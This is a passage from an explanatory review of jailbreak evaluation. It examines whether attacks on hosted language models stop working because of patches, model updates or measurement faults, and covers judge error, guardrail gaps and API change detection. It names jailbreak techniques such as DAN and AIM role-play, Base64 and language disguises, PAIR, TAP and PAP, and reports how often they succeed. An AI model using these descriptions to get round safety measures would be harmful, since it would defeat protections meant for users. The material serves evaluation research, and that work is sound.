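Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, made a similar calculation with records from Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to guard an account, and tried to break into other players' accounts by sending text to the models guarding them. Players could read every attack on their own account and then rewrite their instructions. Chen and colleagues looked at what happened after a successful attack led a player to rewrite them. Their control was the same attacks against other players, whereas the control in the invented example is a different attack on the same target.

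As in the invented example, the repair worked best against the text the defender had seen. The exact text of the original attack became 47.4 points less successful than it was against other players. The fall was 37.8 points for a group that also included very close copies, 24.5 points for a looser group and 16.5 points for the loosest.

The figures come from 2023 and early 2024, mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and amateurs made the repairs by rewriting instructions. A company that retrains a classifier may well do better against variants. Subtracting one estimate from another would not give separate effects, because each group also contains the exact copies and the estimates rest on different sets of 126 to 203 break-ins. Chen and colleagues grouped the attacks by shared wording, so even their loosest group is narrower than an attack family, which can include prompts with no wording in common.

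### Measurement faults that look like patches

A score can fall just as sharply when nobody has changed the target model. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three downloaded models with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back into English. It scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight, under keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It scored 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model judged whether the response gave specific and convincing help. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

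A tester who used keyword matching in March and a model judge in September would see a 93-point fall and might report that the developer had patched the attack. Saving the March responses prevents this mistake, because the tester can then score both sets with the same judge.

Using the same judge on both dates is necessary, but may not be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with a formula. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

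TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The same could happen to one hosted model on two dates. If an update makes its refusals longer or its answers vaguer, the judge's error rates may change even though the true success rate has not.

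Judges can be very inaccurate on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four downloaded models and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Judges do better on a typical benchmark, because people in this study labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the many obvious refusals. But the doubtful cases decide whether an attack looks successful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that submits many slightly altered prompts and keeps any that work, dropped from the highest score of all to the lowest after a correction for the judge's false alarms.

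The people running a benchmark cannot always tell why its scores have fallen. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.57 points on average, compared with 19.8 points in version 0.5. The tested systems may have failed to decode disguised prompts, the judge may have failed to understand disguised answers, or the systems may have recognised the attacks, but the report could not determine which from its results. Only recognition of the attacks would mean that the safeguards had worked, and a system that cannot decode a prompt today may be replaced by one that can.

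The number and arrangement of attempts can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story with one that repeatedly rewrites it. On Vicuna, the story scored 32% with one response per request, and rewriting scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds. With five responses for the story and one search for rewriting, the story scored 66% and rewriting 16%. They ran each version once and do not claim statistical significance, but a difference of this size could easily be mistaken for the effect of a patch that stopped one attack and not the other.

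Randomness in the judge adds to this. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five downloaded models and asked the judge about each prompt repeatedly. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, ASRs were 12 to 24 points lower than when they required one. The difference disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero (temperature controls how random its output is). Under the ten-verdict rule, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut one attack's ASR from 86% to 32%. Some of these comparisons may have used as few as ten prompts, so the exact differences are uncertain.

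A hosted model may give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. A changed answer on a second run is therefore weak evidence that the developer has updated the model.

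Publishing only the prompts that worked can also lead to a later fall in scores that looks very much like the effect of a patch. Suppose that 200 prompts each work half the time. A researcher tries each one once, publishes the 100 or so that worked, and reports 100% success for them. On a retest, about 50 of them will work. Unpublished variants that weren't selected for success will show no such fall, so the calculation in the invented example would wrongly count the 50-point difference as the effect of a patch. To avoid this, the researcher has to run the chosen prompts again and use the result of that second run as the March score.

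Running the whole test on a downloaded model on both dates will catch several of these faults. If the score falls there too, the developer of the hosted model cannot be the cause. This check won't reveal whether the judge misgrades the hosted model's new style of answer. To detect that, the tester needs people to label a sample of responses from each date.

### Why guardrails do worse on new prompts

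Patching should make defences perform better on public prompts than on private ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails, which are safety classifiers that anyone can download, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. An IBM guardrail had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but it classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly.

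These percentages are not quite comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will do well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones, so it will score lower on the new set even if its harmful prompts are no harder. This explains nearly all of the gap for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which scored 51.1% on the public set and 24.8% on the new one. If it handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets, it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation gives about 91% and 30%, so it did do much worse on the new harmful prompts.

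Silent patching cannot explain the gap, since Young ran both sets of prompts on downloaded copies. The developers may instead have trained their guardrails on the public prompts before release, or the new prompts may be harder.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of training on public data more directly. Fomin trained classifiers to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 sets of prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, a typical classifier scored 0.996 when tested on prompts from the same sets as its training prompts, and 0.912 when tested on a set left out of training. For individual sets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points. The test prompts came from the same 18 sets either way, so their difficulty cannot explain these falls. Accuracy fell partly because each set has a recognisable style. A separate classifier could tell which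 set a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a classifier can learn that prompts in a certain style are malicious without learning much about attacks.

The largest of these falls is less than half of Qwen3Guard's gap. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but it suggests that difficulty matters too. Many of Young's new prompts put the request in a business or research setting. In one, somebody who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. A guardrail is meant to block this, but allowing it would not obviously be wrong. *Intent Laundering* (2026) offers further evidence that wording matters. It removes overtly alarming words from the requests in two popular test sets, including HarmBench, while keeping the harmful intent. The ten models tested then looked much less safe, and when used as a jailbreak, the rewording succeeded 90%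 to 100% of the time.

The gap therefore probably reflects both training on public data and harder prompts, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Young also says the results cannot prove that the guardrails had been trained on the test prompts. The security company F5 (2025) reports that general-purpose models show a similar gap between public attacks and new variations of them, but gives no numbers.

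A tester could separate these explanations by running the public and new prompts on a model older than all of them. That model can't have trained on any of the prompts, so a gap between its scores on the two sets would show that the new prompts are harder. If a newer model had a larger gap on its release day, that would suggest it had trained on the public set. If the gap then widened under the same model name, patching would be the likely cause. Checking for this last effect requires testing a hosted model repeatedly, which few researchers have done.

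### When the lower score is the right one

A developer could fairly object that patching is legitimate. If people can no longer copy a working jailbreak from a website, the model is safer, and its score should fall.

In the invented example, 6% is the right answer for someone who wants to know how often the published prompts work today. That question matters because many attackers copy. In the Tensor Trust records, Chen and colleagues found that players reusing texts they had received as victims accounted for 8.9% of the attacks analysed but 23.2% of the successful ones. These copied texts worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. Blocking known prompts therefore removes an unusually effective set of attacks and protects against people who lack the skill to write their own.

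48.1% of the successful attacks used texts that nobody had sent before. For a company that expects attackers to adapt, the 41% success rate on unpublished variants is a better guide than the 6%, though a determined attacker might do better still. To judge whether the model has become harder to attack in general, a reader should look at the control attack, whose success rate fell by only 3 points, too little to show any change. A reviewer deciding whether the original paper found a real weakness needs the 60% from March, because a later patch does not change how well the attack worked then.

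A developer that fixes attacks quickly also deserves more credit than one that leaves them working for a year. The September score is a poor measure of this, since it would be 6% whether the patch came in April or in August. The time between disclosure and the fix would show the difference.

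## What happened when the same jailbreaks were tested again

Few researchers have attacked a hosted model, waited, and attacked it again in the same way. More have compared several snapshots of one model or replayed old attacks on its successors. Such a test can distinguish a targeted patch from a general improvement only if it includes both attacks the developer could have seen before the change and attacks it could not have seen. Most tests used only attacks already public.

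### The same service name every two weeks

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks in early 2024. Their project, later renamed JailbreakRadar, covers 17 attack methods and 160 requests. GPT-3.5 answered 44% of the requests with no jailbreak at all, so an attack's score can include many successes that owe nothing to the attack. For the repeated test they used only methods that need nothing but the target's replies, since OpenAI does not release the weights of these models. These methods included:

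- hand-written templates that people had shared on a jailbreak website
- disguises, such as encoding a request in Base64 or translating it into Zulu
- automated attacks, in which a program keeps changing the prompt. GPTFuzz makes random changes to existing templates. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and TAP does this along several branches at once and drops the weak ones.

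On 16 February 2024, scores on GPT-3.5 fell for every attack except PAIR. The hand-written templates and most of the disguises largely stopped working, while GPTFuzz and TAP stayed fairly stable. On the same date, the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" switched from a June 2023 snapshot to a January 2024 one. The later scores therefore came from a new model, so the drop is not evidence that OpenAI had silently patched the old one.

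GPT-4's results changed less, most likely because its name referred to the same June 2023 snapshot throughout. Only one hand-written template and the Base64 disguise became slightly less effective. Some attacks also scored too low on GPT-4 to fall much further. In the project's main test, another hand-written template scored 73% on GPT-3.5 but only 8% on GPT-4.

The JailbreakRadar test does not separate a targeted patch from a general improvement in the new GPT-3.5 snapshot. The public templates failed on that snapshot, while PAIR and TAP held up. PAIR and TAP write new prompts for each target, so a general improvement should stop them but a block on known prompts should not. However, they could rewrite a prompt up to 50 times per request, so they might keep succeeding even if the model had improved generally. Suppose the new snapshot halved the chance that any one prompt works, from 10%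 to 5%. A template tried once would lose half its successes, but the success rate of an attack with 50 independent tries would fall only from 99% to 92%. Real tries are not independent, so repeated tries would mask the improvement less in practice, but they could still hide it.

### Small shifts under an unchanged name

After the move to the January 2024 snapshot, scores on GPT-3.5 continued to fluctuate slightly. Chu and colleagues hypothesized that OpenAI was still updating the model without changing its version name, and they gave the same explanation for the small declines on GPT-4. These shifts could also have come from run-to-run variation in the models' answers, or from a change in the behaviour of the judge, which was also GPT-4 and scored both targets.

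The date itself can also change a result. Many downloadable models come with a template that inserts today's date into the hidden text before the user's message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only this date on a frozen copy of Llama 3.2 3B, and between 15% and 32% of the previously successful jailbreaks failed. None of the eleven widely used evaluation tools they checked holds the date constant by default.

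The effect on an overall ASR is probably smaller. Zahran and colleagues started from successful jailbreaks, so their figure leaves out any failed prompts that would have succeeded on the new date. On ordinary test questions, a typical model changed from right to wrong or back on 6.6% of questions between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, but these changes mostly cancelled out and its total score moved by about two points. The experiments covered only downloaded models. On a hosted service, the developer's servers may add a date that the tester can't see or control.

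Larger changes can also occur under a fixed model name. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a test unrelated to jailbreaks gave opposite results in May and June 2026 on the same dated GPT-4o snapshot. The researchers confirmed that the procedure and model name were the same, and they call a silent update the only plausible explanation. However, the measured effect was exactly zero in all eight June runs, which might also indicate a fault in the test.

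A shift of a few points in the score of a model whose name hasn't changed is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the developer patched anything.

### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

If a developer still offers older snapshots of a model, a tester can send the same requests to all of them and score the responses with the same judge, without waiting for the model to change. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, did this with three 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, using 390 requests in 13 categories.

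| Attack | March | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts from online communities | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
| Prompts rewritten for each snapshot | over 80% | over 80% | 81.0% |

For the second attack, Takemoto had each snapshot reword the harmful request in milder language until it answered. Takemoto expected the hand-written prompts to lose their effect because a developer can blacklist them, and the rewriting attack to keep working because it makes new prompts for each target. The results matched both predictions.

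This comparison is more informative than the one between templates and PAIR in JailbreakRadar, because both attacks had about the same number of tries. For each request, one attack used 24 hand-written prompts and the other used up to 25 rewritten ones. An attack succeeded on a request if any of its prompts worked. Extra attempts therefore cannot explain why only one attack kept working.

The average also understates how much less effective the hand-written prompts had become. In November they still worked on every question about political lobbying, but GPT-3.5 answered 97% of those without a jailbreak. On questions about illegal activity, which GPT-3.5 always refused when asked directly, they worked 10% of the time, compared with 60% for the rewritten prompts. Across all categories, the November snapshot answered 34.4% of the requests when Takemoto asked up to 25 times without a jailbreak,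 so the hand-written prompts added only 17 percentage points.

The results suggest that the newer snapshots had become better at resisting known prompts but not a fresh attack. Takemoto attributes the decline to unspecified measures by the developer. A block on those exact prompts would produce this pattern, but so would broader training against role-play, because the rewriting attack does not use role-play. Testing unpublished role-play prompts would have distinguished the two explanations, but Takemoto did not include any.

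Selection may also account for some of the decline. People share prompts that work on the model they have, and according to Takemoto, many of these prompts were written for GPT-3.5. Some would probably have failed on a later version even if OpenAI had never seen them. So although Takemoto's test comes closer than JailbreakRadar's to separating the effect of a targeted patch from that of a better model, it does not fully separate them.

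### The DAN prompts of early 2023

Older and weaker evidence comes from "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a series of prompts that told ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. Users kept publishing new versions. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tried four of them 200 times each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, compared with 196 for DAN 7.0, 197 for DAN 8.6 and 200 for DAN 9.0. The researchers attributed DAN 5.0's low score to OpenAI becoming aware of the older patterns and starting to ban them.

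These totals understate the gap between the versions. A quarter of the attempts concerned political campaigning and government decisions, which ChatGPT did not restrict, so every prompt succeeded there. Without those 50 attempts, DAN 5.0 worked 43 times out of 150 (29%) and DAN 9.0 worked every time.

But Liu and colleagues compared different prompts within one study. They had no score for DAN 5.0 from when it was new, so they could not show that its score had declined. It may always have been the weakest version, and its successors may have been better written. The recorded dates do not help, because DAN 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 all have the same one, 25 February 2023. The DAN results are consistent with an arms race between users and OpenAI, but they cannot show that OpenAI patched anything.

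### Replaying old attacks on newer models

Public jailbreaks that worked on 2024 models have little effect on at least some 2026 models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) made almost 47,000 attempts each on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using Base64, ciphers, split requests, DAN-style role-play and similar templates. The attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Chu and colleagues had measured a success rate of 49% for Base64 on GPT-4, and 74% for Base64 combined with instructions on how to begin and style the answer. The developers, requests and judges differ, so the exact size of the drop means little, but these attacks are clearly much less effective than they were.

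*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new models more systematically. The researchers applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 requests and sent the resulting attacks to 12 Llama and GPT models, ordered by release date. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training has improved.

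They judged all the responses with one small model, which picks out the parts of a response that address the original request and then checks whether those parts answer it completely. This strict standard revealed another reason why old results may not repeat. Several methods scored far lower than in their original papers because they reword the request so much that its meaning changes. The target then answers a different question, which a lenient judge counts as a success. Takemoto's rewritten prompts might have this problem too, although it should inflate the scores of all three snapshots.

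Huang and colleagues also tested JailbreakRadar's judging method on 330 responses, leaving out obvious refusals. The method identified nearly every real success, but only 24% of the responses it labelled successful were real successes. JailbreakRadar had reported that its judge agreed with people on 95% of a random sample, but that sample would have included easy cases, and Huang and colleagues ran the method on a different model, GPT-4o-mini. Even so, JailbreakRadar's ASRs may be too high, and a change in the style of GPT-3.5's answers could have affected them.

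JailMeter shows that a fixed collection of attacks works less well on newer models, but not why. Developers could have trained later models against published methods, or improved their safeguards in general. The attacks may also have suited the newer models less well, because Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o-mini to prepare them when a method required a model. Smaller models can also score low because they fail to follow a complicated jailbreak and so give an answer that is useless to the attacker.

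*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) illustrates the problem of fitting an attack to one model. Mitra built a separate set of attacks for each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. A search program modified and recombined prompts, keeping the best one it found for each combination of technique, encoding and kind of harm. Mitra then replayed each set on the other three generations.

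Attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the model generation they were built for, and 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others. For example, the attacks built for Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on that model and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that Google had fixed the weaknesses behind the attacks.

However, new attacks also failed on old models. The sets built for later generations succeeded no more than 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, and Google cannot have patched a model from early 2024 against attacks that did not yet exist. The search had fitted each set to one model. Requests without a jailbreak succeeded 4.6% to 11.3% of the time, so replaying an attack on another generation was hardly better than using no jailbreak.

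The failure of an old attack on a hosted model's successor is therefore weak evidence of a patch, since the attack may have failed only because the successor is a different model. Hand-written templates probably depend less on one model than Mitra's attacks do, because people have used the same templates on many systems, but they can fail for the same reason.

Fresh attacks gave Mitra a more useful measure of general robustness. They succeeded 21.3% of the time on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was easier to break than Gemma 2, both with these attacks and with plain requests. Mitra ran the search three times per model and claims no statistical significance. A larger model confirmed only 34 of 46 responses that the small judge model had labelled harmful.

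The replay results also depended on how success was defined. An earlier version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a success. By that measure, replayed attacks succeeded 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 but only 14% to 18% on Gemma 4, which looked like strong evidence of a general improvement. When Mitra required the answer to be harmful, nearly all the successes disappeared on both models.

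Two other comparisons of 2026 models show little about change over time. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in August, testers looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those with an ASR above 75% in at least one area of misuse. They found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol or for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Because the older models already had a count of zero, the test could not show any improvement in the newer ones, whether through patches or otherwise.

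Jailbreaks had a much smaller effect in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* than in version 0.5, but this was not a repeated test because the two versions used different systems, requests, attacks and judges. The report advises against reading the difference as direct evidence of safer models. Three of the newly tested systems gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the plain requests, which lowered the average effect.

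### Newer versions that were easier to jailbreak

A later version of a model can do worse than an earlier one on the same attack, so developers' changes don't only add protection. Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024) report such a case in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*. In the first step of their attack, the target model helps to rewrite the prompt until it stops refusing. In the second, it revises its own answer to make it more harmful. To see what the second step contributed, Ramesh and colleagues also started it from other texts. They compared the January and April 2024 versions of GPT-4 Turbo on 50 requests, with a person judging the results.

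| Starting text for the second step | January version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the first step (the full attack) | 86% | 92% |
| Harmless answer | 14% | 80% |
| Irrelevant text | 8% | 74% |
| Refusal | 4% | 32% |

The two versions differ by only three requests on the full attack, which could easily be chance, but the other differences are much too large for that. A tester who used only the full attack would have missed a serious new weakness in the April version.

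Patching cannot explain these differences. Ramesh and colleagues ran their experiments on 14 April, five days after the date in the newer version's name, and told OpenAI about the attack before publishing it. A model update can therefore raise an ASR by 66 points even when the developer has not targeted the attack. An update could probably lower an ASR that much by accident too, so even a very large fall does not prove that the developer patched the attack. Better instruction-following may partly explain the rise. On the downloadable Llama 3.1 models, the full attack succeeded 62% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter version and 94% on the more capable 70-billion-parameter one.

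In a more recent example, Franco compared Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5, and added Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, some months later. Franco tested all three with TAP and a simpler method called PAP, which rewords the request once to make it more persuasive and does not adapt to the target's replies. Franco used 7,826 requests for each method, and counted a response as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

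| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR among replies, TAP | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| ASR among replies, PAP | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1 had three times the ASR of Fable 5, and it did worse however many of the five judges Franco required to agree. Under TAP, much of the gap arose because Fable 5 returned nothing to almost half of the attempts. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, the gap shrank to about two points. The missing replies still protect users, but they are little evidence of how hard the model is to jailbreak once it answers. Under PAP the gap remained large, so Fable 5.1 seems to have become much easier to persuade.

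However, the language model that wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1 was newer than the one used for Fable 5, and Franco has not repeated the Fable 5 test with the newer model. Franco argues that a stronger attacking model should have helped both methods about equally, whereas the ASR rose about 18-fold under PAP and less than twofold under TAP. This argument is not fully convincing, because TAP can try again after a badly written prompt but PAP gets only one attempt, so a stronger model might well help PAP more. Franco defends the direction of the difference but not its size.

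Fable 5 also changed. Anthropic added a classifier before the model returned on 1 July, so its score depends on whether Franco tested it before or after that change.

Franco had identified child safety as the most serious weakness in the first round, and the ASR for these requests hardly changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, going from 5.15% to 5.02% across both methods. It fell from 10.2% to 5.5% under TAP but rose from 0.1% to 4.6% under PAP. Franco presents the fall under TAP as evidence that targeted repairs work, but that result alone could easily be mistaken for a successful repair. The study does not show whether Anthropic had tried to repair this weakness.

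Franco generated new prompts for every target, so the comparison is better evidence of general robustness than a replay of old prompts would be. Without a matched test of known attacks, however, it cannot distinguish the effect of a targeted patch from that of a better or worse model. Franco did not run the public disguises against Fable 5.1, so it is unclear whether they stayed blocked while persuasion became more effective.

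## How to tell whether the model behind an API has changed

When an attack stops working on a hosted model, a tester can look for other signs that the model has changed. Most methods compare the model's answers to harmless prompts on two dates. Researchers designed these methods mainly for people whose software or research depends on a stable model. The methods catch some kinds of jailbreak patch much better than others.

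### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by sending them the same questions. The eight tasks included arithmetic, programming and a medical licensing exam, and several scores changed substantially over the three months.

| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
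|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code that works exactly as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that works after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensitive questions answered, with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

Some of these changes had little to do with ability. GPT-4's code mostly stopped working because the June snapshot put formatting marks around it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, more of the code worked in June than in March.

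On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June snapshots. Running the same snapshot twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% was a real difference between the snapshots.

The jailbreak in the table is AIM, a role-play prompt that had the most votes on a website for sharing jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to each snapshot, with and without AIM, and labelled the responses by hand. AIM's success rate on GPT-4 fell by 47 points (±12), far more than chance would explain. GPT-4 also answered about three-quarters fewer of the plain questions, a larger proportional fall than the three-fifths drop in AIM's successes. A general increase in refusals could therefore explain both falls, although OpenAI may also have patched AIM because it was famous. Chen and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably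 given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer. Testing a little-known attack would have helped to separate the two explanations, but they tested only AIM.

The snapshots also had different names, so the study compares successive versions of a model. It does not show that any snapshot changed after its release.

The result for prime numbers drew the most criticism. In the first version of the study, every number tested was prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. They found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither snapshot could test whether a number was prime, and the study had found a change in behaviour rather than a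 loss of ability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures of 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. If the March snapshot still recognised nearly all the primes, it must also have recognised about 70% of the composites, which is much better than always answering "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95% of the composites in the range have such a factor, so most of those that Chen and colleagues added were easier.

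A model that refuses every request looks perfectly safe on a jailbreak benchmark that contains only attacks. The first version of the prime-number test had the same flaw. It contained only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%.

### The same API name two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared results from two dates under the same API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In each 20-turn conversation, a second language model played a user who was drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories, not one attempting a jailbreak. A judge model counted harmful behaviours, such as encouraging the delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help.

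In August 2025 the model's harmful behaviours outnumbered its helpful ones by about ten to one, but in October the helpful ones were clearly ahead. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark, so a difference in procedure might have caused the reversal. However, results for a second model, ChatGPT-4o, hardly changed between the two tests, which makes that explanation unlikely. Each test used only 14 conversations per model, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance.

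OpenAI had not broken any promise, because the name is an alias for whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). But someone who read the August result in October would have been badly wrong about the model behind that name.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that the API and the ChatGPT website gave different results for what OpenAI presents as the same model. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API. Checking the API may therefore not reveal a change that affects people who use the website, and vice versa.

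### Change detection as a hypothesis test

Two samples of a model's answers will almost never be identical, so the tester needs a rule for deciding when they differ too much. Suppose P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x on the first date, and Q(y | x) is the same probability on the second date. The null hypothesis is that the model did not change, so P = Q for every prompt. The tester calculates a test statistic, which measures how far apart the samples are, and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

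The test can report a change when there is none, which is a false alarm, or miss a real change. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, often 5%. The test's power, which is the probability of detecting a real change, depends on the size of the change, the number of samples and the choice of prompts.

A 5% false-alarm rate is much too high for continuous monitoring. A separate test every hour would give about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year, each hourly test may give one only about once in 175,000 times. The same problem arises when a tester checks many features of the text at once. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and uses the correction to keep a chance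 difference in one of them from counting as a change in the model. The stricter threshold reduces power, so the tester needs more data to detect the same change.

A test that finds no change is hard to interpret unless the tester knows how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan adapts the method laboratories use to check their scales. The tester first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The tester then introduces changes of known size to find the smallest one the test detects. For jailbreaks, a tester could do this by running a downloaded model behind a filter that blocks a known share of attacks.

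Kaplan tried the approach on two downloadable models, fine-tuning them on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. One of the models can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its behaviour looked the same as if it had been trained only on correct advice, until more than three-quarters of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A comparison between two dates can therefore miss a change completely if it uses only one reasoning setting, and will mislead if the setting differs between the dates.

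### Log-probability tracking

The cheapest method is to compare the log probabilities that some APIs return along with the text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and these APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones. Log probabilities can reveal changes that the chosen token doesn't. If the probability of a word falls from 80% to 70%, the model will usually still choose it, but its log probability will be lower.

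Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored endpoints in this way. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Every hour, a program sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The prompt can be this simple because retraining usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, and so slightly changes its response to almost anything.
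2. The program compares two adjacent windows of 24 samples, roughly one day with the next. It has to average over many samples because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is the same, depending on the hardware and on which other users' requests the server is processing.
3. For each token i, it calculates the average log probability in the first window, aᵢ, and in the second, bᵢ. If a token is missing from one sample's list, the program gives it the lowest value in that list.
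4. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all n tokens, S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
5. The program reports a suspected change if S is above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint, calculated over 100 values.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 on one day and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 on the next. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2 and the program reports nothing.

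In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the last step with a permutation test. They pooled the samples from both models, split them at random into two groups many times, and counted how often a random split gave a value of S at least as large as the original split by model. If this rarely happens, the models probably differ.

Tests of the method used 290 slightly altered copies of five downloadable models. Success was measured as the probability that a changed model gets a higher S than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 on average and could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Comparing scores on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

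The alarm used in the field is much less sensitive than these results suggest. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Chauvin and colleagues chose this high threshold to avoid false alarms on endpoints whose values fluctuate a lot, but many smaller updates would not reach it.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, but an endpoint can still change because the company running it can compress the model, replace it or change the software around it. The endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, compared with 34 in a combined 31.5 years for the other providers. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none.

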